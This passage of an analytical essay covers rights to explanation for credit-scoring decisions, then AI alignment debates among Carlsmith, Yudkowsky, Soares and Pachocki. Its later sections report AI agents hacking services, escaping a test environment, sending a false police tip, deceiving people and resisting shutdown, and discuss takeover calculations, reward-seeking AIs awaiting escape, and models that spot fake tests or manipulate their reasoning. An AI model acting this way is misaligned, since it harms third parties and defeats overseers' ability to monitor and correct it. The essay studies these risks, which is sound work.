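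On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. A lender could also point out that, for high-risk systems already in use before the new date, the amended Act generally applies to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant would probably do better to rely on the GDPR if the score largely determined the decision.

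Article 86 is also a disclosure rule. The postponed chapter comes closer to restricting a system's reasons. It will require developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output, but it does not limit a system to reasons people would recognize.

### A loan refused on four hundred signals

Suppose a lender scores an applicant by adding up points from 400 weak signals, such as the age of her phone, the time of day she applied and the kinds of shops she uses. She needs 600 points to pass and has 580. To choose which reasons to report, the lender uses a method the CFPB accepts, comparing her points on each signal with the average for applicants who only just passed.

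Say those applicants scored exactly 600 points. She did worse than them on 230 signals, which cost her 46 points in total, and better on the other 170, which gained her 26. That leaves her 20 points short. The four worst signals cost her only 3 points between them. A notice could truthfully list them as

age of telephone; time of application; length of residence; number of recent purchases

but they make up less than 7% of what counted against her. If she raised all four to the average, she would have 583 points and the lender would refuse her again.

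The lender could group signals to explain more of the shortfall. If 60 of them describe her card purchases and together put her 12 points behind, "card purchases" accounts for much more of the refusal than any single signal. But she cannot tell which purchases hurt her, and the withdrawn 2023 circular warned about this kind of vagueness.

Under the approach the CJEU suggested, the lender would tell her what would have changed the result. Suppose that no signal can add more than 2 points. She would then need at least ten changes to gain 20 points, and if 50 signals could each add 2, about ten billion sets of ten would be enough. The lender could truthfully give her a set that she could realistically change or one that includes her age.

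| What the lender tells her | Does it meet the legal standard? | Can she contest it? | Can she act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her score was too low | No | No | No |
| The four worst signals | Probably in the US, but doubtful in the EU | Only by correcting errors worth about 3 points | No, fixing all four is not enough |
| Her card purchases | Possibly too vague in both | Hardly, since she doesn't know which ones | Only by guessing |
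| Ten changes that would have led to approval | Possibly in the EU, while the US also requires the actual reasons | She can check those ten facts | Yes, if she can change them |
| She could borrow €4,000 instead of €6,000 | Not by itself | No | Yes |

The smaller loan is the most useful offer in the table, but she can learn almost nothing from it about why the model refused the larger one. American lenders can combine such a counteroffer with a notice of reasons. Giving someone a way forward is different from explaining a decision, and a system can do the first even if people can't recognize its reasons.

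Contesting the decision is harder. She can show that the lender recorded the wrong phone, but that might gain her less than a point. If she objects that a phone's age has nothing to do with repaying a loan, the lender can reply that it predicts repayment in its records, and nothing in the notice would help her answer. Discrimination would be even harder to detect. Hundreds of signals can together indicate someone's ethnic origin even if none does so alone, and a list of the four that counted most against her would not reveal that. A regulator with access to the model and many applicants' results could test for discrimination, but an applicant can't do so from her own letter.

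Both the number of signals and their strangeness cause the trouble. If 400 familiar facts about income and debt each counted a little, the four worst would still explain very little of the refusal. The notice could state the whole cause if one strange signal accounted for all 20 points, but she still wouldn't understand it. To give her a reason she can use, the lender would need a few factors that matter a lot and whose relevance she can judge.

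### Planning ahead and holding others to account

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation that does not depend on what the law requires. She bases this right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests and values when institutions make decisions about them.

People plan their lives around the rules of banks, employers and public offices, which they can do only if they know roughly what counts in their favor. Someone who learns that they were refused because of existing debts can pay them off before applying again. To complain about a mistake or an injustice, people also need to know enough about how the institution reached its decision to see that something went wrong and know whom to hold responsible.

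Vredenburgh argues that this interest is important enough to place a duty on institutions, provided that the duty is not too burdensome. People cannot easily avoid the institutions that decide on their loans, jobs and benefits, and without explanations they depend on the goodwill of whoever runs them. This is one difference from medicine, where patients accept some treatments that nobody can explain. Patients can normally refuse a drug, and their doctor wants it to work as much as they do. A lender may be content with a model that wrongly rejects many applicants, as long as those it accepts repay.

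If the argument is right, it seems to support limits on which reasons a system may use, as well as honest disclosure of them. Suppose the lender told the applicant exactly how the age of her phone affected her score. She could buy a new one and gain a fraction of a point, but she would be no more likely to repay. If many people did the same, the signal would stop predicting repayment and the lender would drop it, so nobody can make lasting plans around such a rule. Paying off debts, by contrast, raises her score and also leaves her more money for repayments. The interest in planning therefore favours systems that rely on things people can change for good reasons.

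In *No Right to an Explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One reason to agree is that other people can often hold an institution to account on the applicant's behalf. Airline passengers, for example, are safer having inspectors check the engines than they would be with a letter about the engines. In the loan example, an auditor could likewise discover discrimination that no individual notice would show.

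Audits can miss relevant facts, however, because auditors look for patterns across many cases, and the applicant may know things about her own life that are in nobody's data. Perhaps she used her late mother's old phone for a month, or made most of her purchases for a neighbour. She can offer these facts only if she knows they matter. An audit also doesn't help her make plans.

The cost of a readable system falls partly on other applicants, which makes a strict right harder to defend. Imagine 100,000 people who would all repay. An opaque model wrongly refuses 8% of them and a readable one wrongly refuses 10%, so choosing the readable model denies loans to another 2,000 people at first. But some of those refused may use their reasons to get the decision reversed. If a share *r* succeeds with the readable model and nobody does with the opaque one, the two models end up with equally many wrongful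 refusals when

10,000(1 − *r*) = 8,000

which gives *r* = 20%. If more than one in five of the people wrongly refused can successfully contest the decision, the less accurate model leaves fewer of them without loans. If few people appeal, the opaque model does.

The share may not be high, because appeals take time and confidence, and the people who most need a loan may have the least of both. The calculation also leaves out some unreliable borrowers who would argue their way to approval. Still, it shows that a model's accuracy before appeals is the wrong figure to compare. A lender that wants to justify an opaque system by its accuracy should count the errors that remain after people have had a fair chance to object.

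Explanations may still matter when they do not change the result. A person who learns why she lost can see that the institution applied a rule to her instead of dismissing her. How much accuracy to give up for this is a moral question, which cannot be settled by measuring error rates. An explanation presumably justifies a greater loss of accuracy when a court takes away someone's liberty than when a shop declines to sell a phone on credit.

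### Are machines held to a higher standard than people?

An applicant refused a loan by an algorithm might get no better explanation from a human loan officer. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that it is an unfair double standard to demand much more detailed explanations from algorithms than from people. A judge, for example, gives the kind of reasons people ordinarily give each other, which refer to beliefs, aims and evidence, and nobody asks her to describe the activity in her brain. Zerilli and his colleagues also argue that insisting on more detail from algorithms could deprive people of systems that decide better than humans do.

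This is a good argument against requiring a lender to publish every weight in its model, but a much weaker one for excusing it from giving reasons at all, because people in official positions often have to give them. Regulation B treats decisions by employees and by software alike. If an employee refuses a loan after reading the file, the notice must state factors in the file that the employee actually reviewed. If a computer score and an employee's judgement both led to the refusal, the reasons must come from both. The right Vredenburgh defends also applies to any institution, whether it relies on software or on clerks.

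Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli in 2022 that some situations justify demanding more of algorithms than of people. Several differences between a model and a loan officer support this view. An officer cannot weigh 400 faint signals, so even a bad human decision usually rests on something another person could recognize. Different officers also make different mistakes, and an applicant refused at one bank can try another. If many banks buy the same model, she may meet the same mistake at each of them.

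An officer can also answer follow-up questions, and the applicant can judge the answers from a lifetime's experience of other people. A language model can now answer questions too, but its answers may not match what produced the score. However, a lender can rerun the model with one fact changed and see exactly what happens to the score, which is impossible with an officer who remembers the first application. It is reasonable to ask more of a system that is so easy to test, especially when the lender chose it and profits from it.

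EU data protection law applies a double standard, because its right to an explanation of the logic involved covers automated decisions but not an officer's unaided judgement. Someone refused by a prejudiced human may therefore learn less about why than someone refused by a fair machine. This is a reason to require more explanation from institutions that rely on human judgement, as Regulation B already does, rather than to weaken the rules for automated decisions.

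### When an AI agent causes the harm

A credit model only produces a score, but newer systems can act for themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents able to do computer work as well as human experts will also be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. In November 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter opened a *Lawfare* article with a list of examples. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini had broken out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

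O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor its reasoning. For example, the agent that sent the false police tip might have misread its evidence, followed a user's instructions, or knowingly lied to complete its task, and its message could be the same in each case. A misreading suggests a fault in the system, an instruction points to the user, and a knowing lie should worry the developer most. A readable record of the agent's reasoning may be the best evidence of why it sent the tip, although the record can leave out the real reason.

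Accountability does not always depend on that evidence. A law could make developers pay for any damage their agents do, whatever the agents' reasoning, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay when it escapes. The hacked companies would then be compensated without anyone reading a chain of thought. But they would still not know whether the agent was likely to attack them again, and a court could not easily tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

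This kind of accountability requires the developer to keep a record of the agent's reasoning that an investigator can read, and a regulator or court with the power to demand it. The people harmed don't need to read the record themselves. The CJEU takes the same approach to trade secrets, requiring a company to show a judge what it may be allowed to keep from the customer. But a judge can't examine reasoning that an agent never wrote down, so a right to an explanation would have to influence how developers build agents, before anyone is harmed.

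## Must an AI's motives be humanlike too?

A model that predicts protein shapes can use a method nobody understands, because chemists can measure a protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. Obedience is harder to check. One agent might follow instructions because its training tied its choices to the instructions themselves, and another because following them has always earned a high score. They would behave the same way until breaking an instruction earned a higher score.

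A motive is whatever steadily steers a system's choices, whether or not the system has feelings. It determines which results the system aims for, while a method is a way of reaching them. People can accept a method that isn't humanlike if they can check its results. A motive that isn't humanlike is more worrying because it may lead to good behaviour in every case they check and bad behaviour elsewhere.

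In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours, any of which would produce a red barn. If the owner then asked for a grey barn, the AI's behaviour might reveal a preference for bright colours, but it would not reveal one for smooth movements.

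In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a motive humanlike if it is built from human concepts, even if no human has ever had it. An AI's desire to fill the world with paperclips would qualify if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. A recognizable motive can therefore be terrible, so requiring recognizable motives would not by itself make a system safe.

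### How strange drives could end in disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses examples from evolution to explain why they expect such a system to have strange motives. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning to survive the winter, because evolution produced the instinct long before it could produce a brain capable of planning. People like sugar because sweetness once indicated nutritious food, but now that they can make sweets, the same preference harms their health.

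Yudkowsky and Soares think training works in a similar way, strengthening whatever improves a model's score soonest. The training data often don't distinguish helping users from getting them to say they were helped, so a model may learn to flatter. A model can also know what people value without being guided by it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that ChatGPT fed some users' delusions even though it could explain, when asked, why doing so was harmful.

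The comparison with evolution is open to dispute. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to selective breeding instead, because developers, unlike evolution, choose what to select for. Breeders get much closer to what they want than evolution would, but they also get traits nobody chose, such as bad hips in some pedigree dogs.

Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument roughly as follows:

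1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is almost worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and reshape the world to fit its drives.
4. Building a superintelligence with current methods would therefore lead to an almost worthless world.

A small mistake in a goal can matter a great deal when a system pursues the goal as far as possible. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between two things that people value equally, *x* and *y*, but its training has given *x* slightly too much weight. If it maximizes

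1.01*x* + *y*

it will put all 100 units into *x* and none into *y*. If each additional unit counted for less than the one before, so that the system maximized 1.01√*x* + √*y*, it would put about 50.5 units into *x* and 49.5 into *y*. The damage from a slightly wrong weight therefore depends on the form of the goal. If the goal leaves out *y* altogether, however, *y* gets nothing in either case. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current methods are too crude to come as close as a goal with only a value or two missing. He is more worried about a goal that roughly fits people's values in training but that something very different would satisfy best outside it. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* he and Soares say that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme.

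Carlsmith accepts that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme would produce an almost worthless world. He is less sure that current AIs have alien drives. Evolution could not give people the direct goal of spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes, but language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean early in training. Models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour.

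That complaint is fair only where the two theories predict different things. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model with alien drives that had learned to act like a helpful assistant would also behave well in ordinary conversations. Good behaviour there therefore barely helps to decide between the theories, and good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is better evidence. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that current models have strange motives, partly because some of their written reasoning is odd, and he asks what would follow if they did.

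### Refusing power and being trusted with it

Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI with values so good that people could safely let it run the future without being able to stop it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but does not seize power, and in the usual sense it also lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which is close to corrigibility. He wants people to keep control, and even a sovereign with perfect values would take it away from them.

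An AI that only has to refuse dangerous options doesn't need to share people's long-term goals, but it does need motives that concern its own actions. Someone with a firm rule against lying, for example, would refuse to lie today even if refusing would lead to five lies next week, because the rule is not a goal of minimizing lies. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions the same way, obeying an order to shut down even though it then can't obey any later ones.

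He also argues that a desire for power need not lead to an attempt to take it. A simplified version of his account shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a takeover succeeds, *G* what the AI would gain over its best permitted option, *F* what it would lose by failing, and *I* its aversion to the act itself. It attempts a takeover only if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > 0

Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of an AI's many drives to be impossible to satisfy fully, so *G* is always above zero. If success is certain and the AI can find a route it has no aversion to, any gain is enough. But if the chance of success is only 10%, *G* has to exceed 9*F* + 10*I*. Limiting what an AI can do therefore makes strange motives less dangerous without changing them.

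Developers could also reduce *G*. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended motives to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead most people to steal if they had no other way to eat. If an AI has an odd preference that is easy to satisfy, developers can satisfy it so that the AI has less to gain by escaping their control. This would not work for an insatiable drive.

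### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI would be a better immediate aim than a sovereign, but think current methods cannot produce an AI that stays corrigible as it becomes superintelligent. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their account of a puzzle that mathematicians at the institute's workshops failed to solve. Suppose *U*₁ measures how well an AI follows its instructions and *U*₂ measures how cleanly it shuts down. Pressing a button is supposed to switch the AI from maximizing *U*₁ to maximizing *U*₂. Until someone presses the button, the AI has a reason to disable it, because being switched off would lower its expected score on *U*₁.

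A programmer might give the AI a combined goal instead:

*V* = *U*₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and *U*₂ if somebody has

This AI would keep the shutdown button, but it might try to influence whether anyone pressed it. Suppose it expects a score of 10 whether it continues its work or shuts down. After a setback, it expects only 7 from continuing but still 10 from shutting down, so it could gain 3 points by frightening someone into pressing the button. The programmer could rescale the two scores to make them equal again, but the next setback would bring the problem back.

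Carlsmith replies that the puzzle assumes an AI that always maximizes some score for how the world turns out. An AI that checks whether each action follows its instructions doesn't do this, so it doesn't need to protect its future obedience. This is a good reply to the puzzle, but a practical difficulty remains. People will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and Carlsmith concedes that any ban on dangerous methods will hinder that pursuit. A capable planner may then find a harmful method that the ban does not quite cover. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

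Making the rule absolute might not help. Carlsmith expects that an AI would be too cautious to be useful if it could never accept any risk of breaking a rule. But if the rule has only limited weight, a large enough gain can outweigh it. Both problems would arise even if the AI understood the rule exactly as people do.

### Is "reliable enough" good enough for an agent?

Carlsmith's main argument that alien motives might be safe rests on a comparison with image classifiers. He compares a network that finds all the pictures containing cats and chooses one with an AI that finds all the actions fitting a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one. Adversarial examples show that networks do not recognize cats as people do, but he thinks they are still reliable enough on unfamiliar photographs. An AI that identifies permitted actions in a strange way might be reliable enough too.

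He imagines an AI guided by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. The difference makes the AI less predictable, but it does not mean the AI will lie when it matters. Two honest people can also disagree about whether some unusual statements are lies, yet nobody concludes that one of them will be dishonest in the next unusual situation.

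Carlsmith suspects that labelling an unfamiliar photograph requires a less exact concept of a cat than creating the most catlike image possible. He thinks refusing dangerous actions is closer to labelling. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say.

Those other reasons are where an agent differs from a classifier. Suppose an agent considers *N* dangerous actions and wrongly accepts each with probability *e*, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts at least one is

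1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

| Dangerous actions considered | One in a thousand wrongly accepted | One in a million wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

If the dangerous actions also serve the agent's goal best, the agent will choose one that it wrongly accepted. A photograph classifier with an error rate of one in a thousand keeps that rate because nobody is selecting photographs that it gets wrong. The agent's search does select for errors, even if nobody intended it to. Similarly, the medical networks classified most ordinary images correctly but got almost every attacked one wrong.

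The comparison with image classifiers can therefore support trust in an agent only if the agent can take few dangerous actions. Developers can reduce the number by restricting its access to money, computers and other systems, as Carlsmith recommends. The table assumes that errors are independent, but one gap in an AI's concept of harm might keep it from recognizing the harm in a family of similar actions. In that case, the number of families matters more than the number of actions.

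The agent's goal must also not give it a reason to look for gaps in its rules. If an AI is banned from fraud but has a separate drive to make money, that drive will lead it towards whatever kinds of fraud the ban misses. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could instead pursue money only because its instructions say to. If its motive to follow instructions then weakened in a strange situation, it might also pursue money less effectively. It would become less useful, but that is easier to deal with than an AI that is still determined to make money and no longer restrains itself.

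Errors also need to be mild. Mislabelling a cat usually does little harm, and an agent that refuses a harmless request is only a nuisance. Carlsmith is right that an AI can behave strangely without seizing power, but if one did seize power, even once, the error might be impossible to undo. He accepts that AIs capable of destroying the world must meet a far higher standard than image classifiers.

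Finally, passing its tests must not be the agent's reason for behaving well. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside when he makes the comparison, since an image classifier isn't trying to win its developers' trust when it labels cats correctly. One reader objected that an AI seeking only reward would naturally behave well while its developers could control it and stop once it could escape. Its good record would then be weak evidence of what it would do after escaping.

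Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that current AIs may only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would meet them constantly, because its intelligence would give it options that nobody had before. Carlsmith replies that developers could make the change more gradual by increasing an AI's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then testing it at its new level before giving it more freedom.

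This makes the comparison more convincing for moderately capable agents in restricted settings than for a superintelligence that can invent its own options. Carlsmith largely agrees. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to refuse power, and he hopes less capable AIs can help researchers find a way to avoid this.

### Pachocki's "alien mind"

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence (Pachocki, 2026). People therefore cannot assume that it follows human principles by default, or that it will apply them to new situations as a person would. He calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment.

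Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what people have asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone tries to manipulate it. He considers value alignment more important in the long run and says future AIs must keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them.

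He finds weaknesses in both main ways of training for alignment. Developers can reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but that behaviour may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. They can also draw on examples of good conduct in human writing, for instance by training a model to take on the character of a helpful assistant. If they then train that model hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

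Pachocki gives a real example of incomplete restraint. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Carlsmith's essay predates the attack, and his optimism depended partly on how well good behaviour had carried over to new situations. The incident weakens that evidence but does not show that the agents had an alien goal. They could have been trying to finish an ordinary task while respecting one prohibition and missing the principle behind it.

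Pachocki is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and he expects further progress. But he also says researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization and probably won't develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Until they do, he thinks testing whether alignment methods work is arguably even more important than the methods themselves. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

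### What a rule about motives would require

A rule requiring recognizable motives would have to make developers show that a system's stated motive guides its choices, not just write down a good one. They would also have to show that the motive would still guide the system when it had a real chance to do harm and believed nobody was watching.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in ordinary ethical language how the company wants its model to think and act. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the writer Zvi quotes the company's explanation that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts because the model learned from human text. Yet Anthropic concedes that training may leave a model with flawed values without the model knowing, so for now it wants Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethical judgement.

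Another proposal is to build AIs with humanlike social and moral drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers this for a hypothetical AI that works like a brain, but says nobody yet knows what code would produce such drives.

Testing can rule out some motives. A tester who suspects schmonesty can look for situations where it would permit a lie that honesty forbids. Carlsmith suggests keeping some of these tests out of training, so that the model does not just learn to pass them. But the most important difference might appear only when a lie would give the AI lasting power, and nobody can safely stage a real opportunity like that. Testers can fake one, but a model that recognizes the fake may behave as it would in any other test.

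A model's written reasoning could reveal a motive that isn't apparent from its behaviour. Pachocki says OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this, partly because models can do more without words. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.

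Researchers can also look inside the model, but they would need to identify its concepts precisely. A feature labelled as coffee in Llama 3.1 turned out to respond to "coffin". Similarly, a feature labelled "honesty" could represent schmonesty, and checking it on ordinary examples would not reveal the difference. Pachocki hopes that monitors trained on a model's internal activity can add to what its written reasoning reveals.

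Therefore, no current method can verify that a capable agent has the motives its developer describes. A regulator could instead require evidence that the agent refuses specified dangerous actions in tests it was not trained on, and new tests whenever its abilities or access to other systems increase. An agent with strange but dependable motives could pass, which is consistent with Carlsmith's argument. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity could pass too, so the regulator would also have to limit what the agent could do afterward.
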